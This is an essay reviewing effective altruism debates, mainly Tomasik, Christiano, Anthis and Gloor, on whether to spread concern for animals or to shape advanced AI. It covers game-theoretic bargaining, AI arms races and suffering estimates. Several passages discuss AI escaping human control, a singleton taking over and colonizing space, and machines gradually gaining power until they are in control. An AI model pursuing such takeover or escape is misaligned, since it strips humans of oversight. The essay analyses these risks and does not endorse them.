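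Whether changing people's values can change the far future depends on how AI gets its goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that AI should try to satisfy human preferences, which would give weight to animals insofar as people care about them. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum concluded that advocates would then have to persuade the general public. If a small group chose the goals directly, advocates would need to persuade that group, and even a century of successful campaigning elsewhere might have no effect.

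### Christiano's objection and Tomasik's change of mind

In *Against moral advocacy*, published two months after Tomasik's essay, Christiano (2013) argued mainly that changing long-term social values would not be particularly desirable even if advocates could do it. He also thought it far-fetched that they could.

Part of his case was about cooperation. Groups that try to increase their share of the future at one another's expense can all end up worse off. Suppose two movements of equal size want different futures, and each has a budget it can spend in one of two ways. Spending it on a project that both want, such as survival, raises *P* by 5 percent of its starting value of 0.4. Spending it on persuasion moves five percentage points of future power from the other movement to itself. The expected value of the future to the first movement, calculated as *P* times its share, is as follows:

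| First movement's choice | The other supports the shared project | The other persuades |
|---|---|---|
| Support the shared project | 0.220 | 0.189 |
| Persuade | 0.231 | 0.200 |

Each movement gets more by persuading, whatever the other does. So both persuade and get 0.200 each, although they would have got 0.220 each by cooperating. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and call the choice that harms the other side "defection". The temptation to defect is greater with dozens of movements, because each bears only a small part of the loss it causes. Someone who doubts that survival is good can replace it in this example with another shared project, such as better institutions for settling disputes.

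Christiano also expected people's values to converge as they reflected, because he thought the range of human values was not very broad. If so, advocates gain little by winning, since the other side would have ended up with similar values. And if others would reject the advocates' view after careful thought, advocates should worry that the mistake may be their own. In a passage that later critics of values spreading quoted, he guessed that getting another 10 percent of the world to share his values would make the future less than 1 percent better through its effect on far-future values.

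Tomasik had anticipated the problem of cooperation in his essay. An objector asks what would happen if everyone promoted their pet values and nobody worked on extinction. Tomasik replies that Bob's decision would hardly affect other people's. Even if nine friends with other goals copied him, extinction work would lose only 10 times as much as from his withdrawal alone, and persuasion might be 10 or 100 times as effective. In the table above, this amounts to advising Bob to defect because the others will not notice.

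He later added a note to the top of the essay saying he disagreed with it "insofar as it encourages defection on multi-agent prisoner's dilemmas". He wrote that he had initially resisted Christiano's arguments but was coming to find compromise more persuasive than he had realized. The note is undated, but it links to Christiano's post, so he must have written it after 13 June. By 26 July he had begun a long essay on compromise. In March he had already warned suffering reducers against making enemies, so in April he apparently saw no conflict between staying on good terms with people and competing with them for converts.

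In the note, Tomasik still thought that everyone should welcome helping people discover what they really care about through arguments and thought experiments. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives the example of a campaigner against the death penalty. If she persuades people with evidence and clear reasoning, she leaves them better informed, which most of them want, but if she uses deceptive images and ominous music, she only moves power from one side to the other. Two lobbies that fight in this second way would both gain by cancelling their campaigns and giving the money to a cause they share.

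Tomasik imagined a farmer named Joe who believes in slavery and does not want his mind changed, even by good arguments. He accepted that persuading Joe would technically harm him by Joe's own standards. But people who share Joe's view have so little power over the future that a bargain weighted by power would be almost entirely against slavery. The same reasoning would give little weight to suffering reducers, who also have very little power.

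Baumann found the zero-sum objection interesting but thought it did not apply to the kind of advocacy he had in mind. He argued that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites, since nobody wants to make total welfare as low as possible. He also pointed to ordinary politics, in which groups promote their own priorities and then bargain in parliament. This is not ideal, but it works to some extent.

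Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* has since disputed the expectation of convergence, giving reasons to expect very limited agreement in the end. It acknowledges that people with very different outlooks agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, and that many moral disputes are really about facts. For example, two people may disagree over legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Limited agreement would weaken the half of Christiano's case that relies on convergence but strengthen the other half, because the more people's final values differ, the more they stand to lose by fighting over them.

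### Dickens: weak evidence and uncertain values

Michael Dickens generally agreed with the arguments for values spreading when he gave his entire donation budget to The Humane League in 2014 and to Animal Charity Evaluators in 2015. In September 2015 he explained why he had changed his mind. He saw no obvious flaw in Tomasik's mathematics, but its inputs came from intuition rather than evidence about how easily values change.

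He also noticed that the mathematics favours promoting the least common values. Many people already care about animals, so advocates would find it hard to increase the number who do by a large percentage. By Tomasik's reasoning, Bob should promote utilitronium, which almost nobody wants, before concern for animals. The same reasoning favours promoting concern for digital minds over concern for farm animals.

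Dickens believed he had reflected on his values more carefully than 99.9 percent of people. About seven million others had still reflected as carefully, and many of them disagreed with him, so he thought he should be cautious about spreading his views. He was also hopeful that concern for others would keep widening without a special effort, and he expected biases to explain most disagreement with utilitarianism. Tomasik replied in the comments that "one man's bias is another's intrinsic value". Evidence could not settle this, because they disagreed about whether a moral view can be mistaken.

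They also disagreed about lock-in. Dickens put the chance that civilization would collapse within a century at perhaps 20 percent, and thought this considerably more likely than getting stuck with bad values that don't kill everyone. Tomasik replied by considering the other 80 percent. If people built human-level AI in that time and kept control of it, he expected most such systems to favour particular values or groups, as powerful institutions always have. Dickens admitted that he had not thought of this in many hours of considering the subject. He came away trusting his own reasoning about the far future even less, and did not return to favouring values spreading.

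He made an exception for advocacy aimed at a few influential people. He thought persuading AI researchers to care about animals might be the most effective thing anyone could do, though he knew of nobody doing it. He had become more willing to give to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute because its director valued non-human animals.

### Widening moral concern or aligning AI

Anthis argued for values spreading in 2018 under the name *moral circle expansion*, which means getting people to give moral consideration to beings they now neglect. He compared it with AI alignment, which he defined as making it more likely that artificial general intelligence behaves as its designers want. When he first joined the effective altruism movement, he favoured work on AI alignment and on building the movement, but he later switched to animals. People therefore moved between these causes in both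 directions.

Anthis thought the expected value of the far future was close to zero, because he expected great harms as well as great goods. If so, improving the far future could be worth a lot, even though making sure it happens is worth little. He put the chance that moral concern would fail to reach all sentient beings at roughly 5 to 30 percent, and called this a very intuitive estimate. He worried most about small or strange artificial minds, such as a program that mines asteroids and has no face.

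His comparison went as follows:

| Consideration | Which cause Anthis thought it favoured |
|---|---|
| Size of the possible effect | Widening concern, by about two to one, which he considered a weak reason |
| Number of futures in which the work matters | Widening concern, slightly |
| Ease of making progress | Alignment, slightly, because technical research tends to be easier than social change |
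| Durability | Alignment, if goals are never locked in |
| Neglect | Widening concern, strongly |

The case for widening moral concern therefore depends mostly on how neglected that work is. Its funding was similar to that of alignment if farm-animal charities are included. Animal Charity Evaluators and its top charities had a combined budget of around $7.5 million in 2016, against an estimated $6.6 million for alignment. But Anthis knew of only one organisation in effective altruism that explicitly tried to widen concern for the sake of the far future, the Sentience Institute, which he had co-founded the year before. He also expected the imbalance to last, because people have selfish reasons to want AI under control but none to care about computer programs that mine asteroids.

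Anthis did not think Christiano's objection applied to him. He wrote that when he talked about moral circles, nobody ever told him "But I like to keep my moral circle small!" People seemed happy to change this value, unlike their religion or their loyalty to family. But he conceded that there would be more opposition to including insects, and still more to including simple computer programs. Tomasik's group thought these beings would account for most of the suffering, so Christiano's objection is strongest in the cases that mattered most to them.

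Gregory Lewis, who had donated $1,000 to the Sentience Institute on condition that Anthis publish the post, was not persuaded by it. He argued that wider moral concern was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good outcome from AI. Designers indifferent to animals might still build a system that learns better values than theirs, while kind designers might be selfish in other ways or lose control in an arms race. He thought that ranking moral concern alongside AI safety in general required believing in a kind of "AI immaculate conception", in which only people free from sin can create a machine that does not err. He added that if the designers' attitudes are what matters, advocates should try to influence the designers directly, and something like a petting zoo at the AI company DeepMind would be a better investment than abolishing factory farms.

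Anthis thought that reaching out to researchers directly would cause a backlash, and doubted that anyone could move them far from the views of people around them. He preferred farm-animal campaigns because factory farms, like the futures he feared, hold vast numbers of sentient beings that most of society ignores. He explained why such campaigns might help, but didn't show that they would reach whoever builds the first powerful AI in time.

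Another reader asked why the same reasoning did not favour wild animals, which are more numerous and more neglected. Anthis answered that he had been giving them lower priority for a couple of years, because he expected little of the worst future suffering to come from nature. He thought advocacy for digital minds was better in almost every respect for anyone looking for a very neglected cause. This is the clearest statement in these debates of why concern about the far future might lead a person away from wild animals, and it came three years after Tomasik's circle made that move.

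Others expected that an aligned AI could work out the right moral circle for itself. Yudkowsky had proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, an idea known as coherent extrapolated volition. Anthis doubted that this would reliably include insects or small digital minds, since the result could depend on the values people started with. When one commenter suggested designing a better process of reflection, Lukas Gloor replied that giving such a process the properties one wants inevitably conflicts with letting people keep their goals. Many people would see a process that always ended with concern for insects as a trick.

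### Whether concern for animals lasts

All sides of this dispute needed to know whether changes in attitudes last, but they had little evidence. Dickens pointed out that it is hard to measure even whether animal charities reduce meat-eating, let alone whether they change people's basic views of animals. Someone who stops eating chickens after reading a leaflet may not teach their children that chickens matter.

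Researchers know more about whether concern for one group carries over to another. Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, presented evidence that when individuals or societies become more concerned for some outlying groups, concern for others becomes easier. Activists had been counting on this effect. The animal advocates at Sentience Politics, in an article now on the Center for Reducing Suffering's website, suggested that work for farmed animals might make people care more about wild animals and other sentient beings, and that legal rights for some animals would set precedents for more. The finding is some evidence against spindoctor's worry that sympathy for farm animals might never reach wild ones, but it doesn't show how long either kind of sympathy lasts.

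The historical evidence is mixed. Baumann cited democracy, feminism and anti-racism as large, lasting changes brought about at least partly by advocacy. But he acknowledged that new technology might have driven some of them. Some people argue, for example, that industry made slavery obsolete. Campaigns can also provoke a reaction that cancels their effect. Baumann suggested that the Westboro Baptist Church, an American group notorious for its hatred of gay people, may have created more activists for gay rights. He thought concern for animals was less likely to produce an organised opposition, since people who ignore it rarely feel threatened by it.

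Baumann's best reply to the problem of drift was that recruits can do something useful before their values fade. Some may go on to shape AI or other events of the next few decades, in which case the long-run distribution of opinion hardly matters. This defends values spreading only as a way of finding people to do other work. Baumann was fairly agnostic about whether values spreading was better than influencing technology directly, and suggested combining the two by influencing the values of the people who shape the technology.

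Effective Thesis' *Moral circle expansion*, a page that suggests research topics to students, still lists how far changes in values persist as something researchers need to understand. Its examples are movements against slavery and for women and animals, the oldest of which is only a few centuries old. Someone who expects values to be locked in within a century can take encouragement from that record, but it is almost no help to someone who expects them to keep drifting for millions of years.

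## Why AI and cooperation became the preferred lever

Instead of trying to win over the general public, suffering reducers could try to influence the people who build advanced AI and the conditions they work under. Tomasik moved in this direction between late 2012 and mid-2014, and his case rested on three premises:

1. Advanced AI will probably determine what happens in the far future.
2. An AI that escaped human control would colonize space too, so work on AI mostly affects what kind of future there will be.
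3. A small minority can expect more from a bargain than from a fight.

### How AI came to look decisive

Tomasik took years to accept the first premise, as he describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay he began in May 2014. In the fall of 2005 he read the futurist Ray Kurzweil and assumed that Kurzweil was crazy. He followed the Singularity Institute from 2006, but its name embarrassed him. He then studied machine learning at college and decided that AI programs were "just a bunch of hacks". By about 2009, cognitive science had led him to see the brain as a collection of procedures that look just as dumb up close, so the gap between brains and existing programs seemed to be one of degree. In the essay he gives a roughly 75 percent chance that people will build human-level AI within about 300 years, barring a major disaster.

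He expected AI to matter more than biotechnology or nanotechnology because it would make the decisions. It could also hold on to power better than any king, since it could reprogram its servants to want to obey. He therefore thought that competition among AIs would eventually end in a singleton, either because one faction won or because the rivals reached a stable agreement.

The second premise follows from what an AI would need. More computers and a better understanding of the universe help with almost any goal, and an AI could get more of both by expanding into space. Tomasik thought that even an AI whose only goal was to press its own reward button might expand, to guard against aliens or to find out whether physics allowed more presses before the stars died. An engineered plague, by contrast, could kill everyone and leave no one to colonize space. He therefore much preferred research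 on controlling highly capable AI to work on simpler automated weapons, which might kill many people but would not colonize space.

The third premise came from thinking about who would hold power. In his essay on space colonization, Tomasik guessed that some people would keep developing AI and space travel whatever the critics did, and that these people would hold most of the world's power and be the ones who most wanted to colonize space. He proposed letting them colonize space if they gave more weight to preventing suffering. In his 2013 interview with Southan, he warned that one faction could gain great power and run "roughshod" over everything the others cared about.

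### A bargain over wild animals

Tomasik explained the case for compromise with an example about wild animals. In it, two groups are racing to build the first AI with general human-level ability, and the winner will decide what happens to everything within reach. Deep ecologists want to keep natural ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if most habitats disappear. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning, and rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0. Fighting therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 for each side.

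But suppose the ecologists care more about the variety of species and large, majestic animals than about the number of termites. The welfarists could offer to remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. They would keep some of every species and add robots or simulations that do not suffer. Tomasik guessed that the ecologists would find this about 60 percent as good as winning. Both sides would then be certain of getting about 60 percent of what they want, instead of having an even chance of everything or nothing.

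To find the terms of a deal when one side is stronger, he assumed that if the welfarists get *x*, the ecologists get 100 − *x*²/100. Under this formula, the ecologists lose only 1 point by giving the welfarists their first 10. He then applied a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies the two sides' gains over fighting and picks the deal with the largest product. The last row of the table extends his example to a movement with one chance in a hundred.

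| Welfarists' chance of winning | Fighting: welfarists | Fighting: ecologists | Bargain: welfarists | Bargain: ecologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 61 | 63 |
| 20% | 20 | 80 | 33 | 89 |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 6 | 99.6 |

(Tomasik, working in steps of two, put the middle bargain at about 34 and 88.) In the last row, the welfarists get about six times what they could expect from fighting, and the ecologists also do slightly better. The argument therefore suits people with few allies, though 6 points out of 100 would still leave them far from what they want.

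The case for a deal depends heavily on the formula. If every gain for one side were an equal loss for the other, no deal would beat fighting for people who don't mind risk. Some agents would even prefer to fight, such as one Tomasik imagined that values a happy brain by the square of its size. To this agent, a guaranteed half of all matter is worth a quarter of the maximum, while an even chance of getting all of it is worth half. He thought such agents were rare, because most people satisfy their strongest wishes first and care less about each further gain. Someone who wants one immortal copy of herself, for example, would much rather have a guaranteed small share of the universe than a tiny chance of controlling all of it. Shulman had also pointed out to him that dislike of risk makes a deal more attractive still.

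Such bargains reward power, which Tomasik disliked but saw no way around. He thought the wild-animal movement was still small but could grow a great deal, so it should not settle early for too little. He compared the movement to a startup deciding when to sell. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

Much of this reasoning came from Shulman, who had won him over to cooperation despite his initial resistance.

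### Keeping a bargain

A deal is useful only if both sides keep it. Tomasik argued that people with different goals face a prisoner's dilemma each time they decide what to fund or which policy to support. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had run tournaments in which computer programs played this game repeatedly. The most successful programs were "nice", meaning they never cheated first, and "provocable", meaning they answered cheating in kind.

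The earlier example of two movements that can either support a shared project or poach each other's followers shows why this works. A movement that poaches while the other cooperates gains 0.231 − 0.220 = 0.011. If the other then retaliates, each gets 0.200 instead of 0.220 in the next round, a loss of 0.020 that more than cancels the gain. Tomasik concluded that suffering reducers should not be the first to work against the people who want to colonize space, but could withdraw their help for a while if they got nothing in return.

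Tomasik called the race to build the first general AI a one-shot dilemma, because nobody can punish a winner who controls everything. Repeated dealings can build trust beforehand, but a faction has the strongest reason to break its promises when it is about to win and the others can no longer respond. He admitted that deals are much harder to enforce in the "wild west" of AI development than in a society with courts, and called for urgent research on the problem.

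Others doubted Hanson's claim that all sides can expect more from compromise than from all-out conflict. In a reply, Econlib (2009) asked whether some people have a comparative advantage in conflict, and pointed out that one willing combatant is enough to start a conflict. Tomasik's framework accounts for such an advantage, since a side that fights well can demand a larger share. He cited the political scientist James Fearon's argument that two states with perfect information should always prefer a settlement that reflects each one's chance of winning. In practice each side may overrate its chances or bluff about them, and Tomasik thought this might explain why people compromise less than his argument predicts.

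Small trades, like the one Ord described in *Moral Trade* (2015), are easier. Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about poverty. Paul gives up meat, and in return Victoria gives more to charities that fight poverty. Each thinks the world is better for it. Each has something the other wants and can see whether the other is keeping the deal, but people who want to reduce suffering in distant galaxies would have neither advantage by default.

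### What the early essays recommended

*Gains from Trade through Compromise*, from July 2013, encourages support for moral tolerance, democracy, trade, social stability and global governance. It also considers a parliament for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. Each exchange of messages would take about 110 million years, and members could hardly check whether agreements were being kept in distant galaxies. Tomasik therefore thought that the factions should agree before anyone launches the first probes, either to divide up space or to send out only what they had all approved. He doubted that even this would last for billions of years, because an AI's goals might drift.

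That December, Tomasik's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) applied the argument to countries. He thought there was a decent chance that governments would build general AI first, and that the first country to do so could take over the world. Racing countries would be tempted to skimp on safety, and the winner would be less inclined to consider anyone else's values. His remedies included better ways to verify arms agreements, stronger treaties and international institutions, research on how arms races start, and eventually some form of global government.

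Tomasik was unsure how much promoting international cooperation would achieve. His text has changed since 2013 and now quotes Ted Greenwood's 1986 claim that no arms agreement had ever stopped a technical advance that the United States wanted and was able to make. Tomasik still counted the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers as successes. He suspected that technical research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had higher expected value, and recommended international cooperation mainly to donors who did not want to fund MIRI. A friend had warned him that writing about an AI race might start one. He thought the risk was small, because the idea of super-powerful AI was already in popular films and governments that thought about it decades ahead would have time to negotiate.

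*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) later argued that an AI race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each side likes joint restraint best and races only for fear that the other will. It argues that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race also risks war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and damage to liberal democracy, so states that care most about survival should want to cooperate. If this is right, Tomasik's emphasis on verification was well placed, since the two sides mainly need reassurance. But leaders who think they can control the technology may still want to win the race.

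In the 2014 essay, Tomasik set out a longer plan. Suffering reducers should first spend five to ten years working out whether they want humans to control general AI. If they do, they should spend another five to ten years building contacts with researchers, then ten to twenty lobbying for safety research funding. Tomasik expected governments to take over after that. He advised against confronting AI developers or trying to slow them down in the short term, because they were "the allies we need most".

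He also scored possible projects out of ten for their value to suffering reducers. The copy on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site was last updated in January 2019, so the scores may be later than 2014. He gave 10 to research on whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering, and to safety work designed specifically to prevent suffering. He gave 4 to general work on controlling AI and 3 to studying the economics and politics of its arrival. He gave only 2 to influencing the moral values of the people likely to control AI, partly because he regarded it as defecting against everyone else. In December 2012 he had thought that influencing an AI's values would matter most if a single AI took over, so his acceptance of compromise had changed what he wanted to do about AI.

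Promoting cooperation on an AI's values also scored 2. He supported the idea but expected individuals and groups to push their own agendas, and he noted that millions of altruists were already working on the politics involved. The scores therefore rank research above diplomacy, even though he called compromise one of the most important projects for people who want to reduce suffering.

### Whether safer AI means less suffering

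The 10 for basic research reflects a real doubt. Most people worried about AI want to keep it under human control, but for someone who counts only suffering, control is good only if humans would cause less of it than a rogue machine. Tomasik listed the main sources of suffering in each case and attached numbers that he described as made up:

| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
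| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Ways to create more universe or more computation | −100 | −70 |
| Extreme behavior that humans would avoid | −10 | not listed |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | not listed | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | not listed | −15 |
| Nature, preserved or simulated | not listed | −3.2 |
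| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | not listed | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

Human empathy improves some of the entries, for instance by making experiments gentler, and people might look for ways to reduce suffering that a machine would ignore. But people also want rich simulated worlds full of minds like their own, and some of those minds might have terrible experiences. Elsewhere in the essay, Tomasik says that a first guess may favor the human-inspired AI. The numbers favor the rogue AI by about 18 points, but that gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the large entries, so it gives a suffering reducer no reason to prefer either outcome.

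Another of his points is more useful because it concerns the effect of safety research itself. An AI with random goals, such as making paperclips, has almost no reason to create humans. A successfully aligned AI might create many, but people could notice and fix problems. The worst case may lie between them. Suppose researchers nearly succeed in giving an AI the goal of creating happy human lives, then lose control of it. It might fill space with inaccurate copies of people, made with few resources, who go mad in an alien environment. If this is right, making AI somewhat safer could increase expected suffering even if making it completely safe would reduce it.

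Tomasik responded by looking for designs that would "fail safe", causing little suffering even if people lost control of them. An AI that tries to minimize something has less reason to create new universes than one that tries to maximize something, and a simple goal may require fewer complex helpers that can suffer. He saw a problem with the most obvious safeguard, stopping a rogue AI from colonizing space, because anyone who could do that could probably control the AI anyway.

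*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) reached a similar position. It argued that superintelligence could cause extreme suffering or help prevent it, that some ordinary safety work also guards against such suffering, and that there may be further safeguards aimed specifically at it. This seems the most defensible version of the second premise. Suffering reducers should pay attention to AI because it could make the future much better or much worse, but they still have to ask whether each piece of safety research would help.

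### Gloor's case and Vinding's reply

Lukas Gloor gave the fullest summary of the argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He called AI "the ultimate lever" for influencing the future because of its stability and scale. The US Constitution still matters after more than two centuries, and the League of Nations failed but helped to shape the United Nations, but a superintelligence would guard its goals far more carefully than any institution and might stay in control for millions of years. It would also turn more matter and energy into computation than any other colonizer. In a future without such AI, Gloor argued, the effects of good work would gradually fade as societies changed.

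Gloor added war between space-faring civilizations to the usual list of ways AI could cause vast suffering. He thought most of the expected suffering would come from a few rare scenarios that go very badly, just as a few very large wars cause most war deaths. His tentative practical suggestions included raising awareness of suffering-focused ethics, of prejudice against animals, and of the possible suffering of "weird" minds, particularly among people likely to control an AI's goals. Tomasik had scored that kind of work low because it was uncooperative, so the two agreed more on the importance of AI than on what to do about it.

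In 2018, Magnus Vinding published a long critique of Gloor's essay, objecting mainly to the idea of a single machine that outsmarts everyone. He argued that humans dominate other animals largely because of tools, institutions and knowledge spread across very many people, and he expected the power of AI to be spread out in the same way. In a related essay, *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, he argued that getting AI to do "what we humans want" is a less well-defined problem than many people think. Gloor's own concerns show why this matters, since people who want to fill space with life and people who fear the suffering it would bring can't both get what they want from the same AI.

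Tomasik had already accepted much of the point about concentrated power. In early 2014 a friend convinced him that limited computing power would make progress gradual and spread it through society. He also saw merit in the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall's argument that an AI trying to overtake the world by improving itself would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, so it would do better to specialize and sell its services. In a note added in November 2015, Tomasik wrote that he increasingly expected AI to develop slowly, more like the internet than like a single agent. He thought this made work on general AI somewhat less important and cast doubt on the rule that directly shaping such AI matters more than everything else.

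Gradual progress in AI doesn't make the outcome safe. Tomasik described the world economy as a kind of paperclip maximizer that already pursues output in ways no individual chose, and he thought machines could slowly gain wealth and political influence until they were in control. But if AI takes over this way, governments, companies, courts and voters will all help decide its goals, not just a few engineers. That makes bargains between groups more important and restores some of the value of ordinary advocacy. Vinding's criticism therefore weakens Gloor's case for a single lever much more than it weakens Tomasik's case for compromise.

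### What looked neglected in 2015

By February 2015, when Tomasik wrote on Reducing Suffering about short-term and far-future charity, AI already seemed less urgent to him because of the publicity around *Superintelligence* and Musk's gift. Extra effort achieves less in a field that others are rushing into, and he had come to believe that someone was already working on most problems he could think of. He named three topics that were less mainstream than they should be: wild-animal suffering, insect suffering in particular, and negative utilitarianism. He thought intellectually interesting subjects would attract clever people anyway, whereas these three required a moral commitment that most researchers would not make. On neglectedness alone, his advice favored the causes he had started with.

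He was right that AI would attract attention, but he underestimated how quickly. In the 2014 essay, he expected AI safety to become a mainstream political topic like nuclear security within perhaps 25 to 50 years, and it took about ten. He was also wrong to think there was plenty of time. He wrote that humanity was waking up "many decades in advance" of the most serious problems, and his median guess for human-level AI was about 90 years away. In one of his invented scenarios, people began trusting software assistants with mundane tasks in 2035. By late 2026, AI agents were already doing skilled work that took people a day or more. Several rival companies were building the strongest systems, which fits his picture of AI spreading through society.

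This undermines his reason for feeling less urgency, because a problem can attract much more money and still be neglected if it arrives several times sooner than expected. He had allowed for this possibility in his essay, arguing that early safety work does the most good if AI comes sooner and faster than people expect, so it could be worth funding even if that seemed very unlikely.

The part of the subject he cared about most has stayed small. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that people who make AI policy have largely overlooked the risk of large-scale intense suffering. It also covers AI that does exactly what its makers intend, because aligning such systems with current values could lock in "our present moral blind spots". Farming is one example, since an AI that faithfully served today's consumers would help produce cheap meat.

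People concerned about animals have begun working on AI policy as it develops. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance* starts from proposals that others have made for national security, economic stability, or protection against cyberattacks, bioweapons and human extinction. It examines whether each proposal would help reduce suffering, and how to change those that would not. It also raises questions about animals, the long-term future and artificial minds that may suffer, which policymakers might otherwise leave out. For example, a law requiring companies to report harm their systems do to people could also cover harm to farm animals.

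Additions of this kind resemble the early concessions in Tomasik's bargain, since the majority gives up little and the minority could gain a great deal. But the welfarists in his example had some chance of winning the race, which gave the ecologists a reason to deal with them. Animal advocates have no realistic prospect of building the most powerful AI, so they have to rely on votes, public pressure and the mild concern for animals that most people already have.
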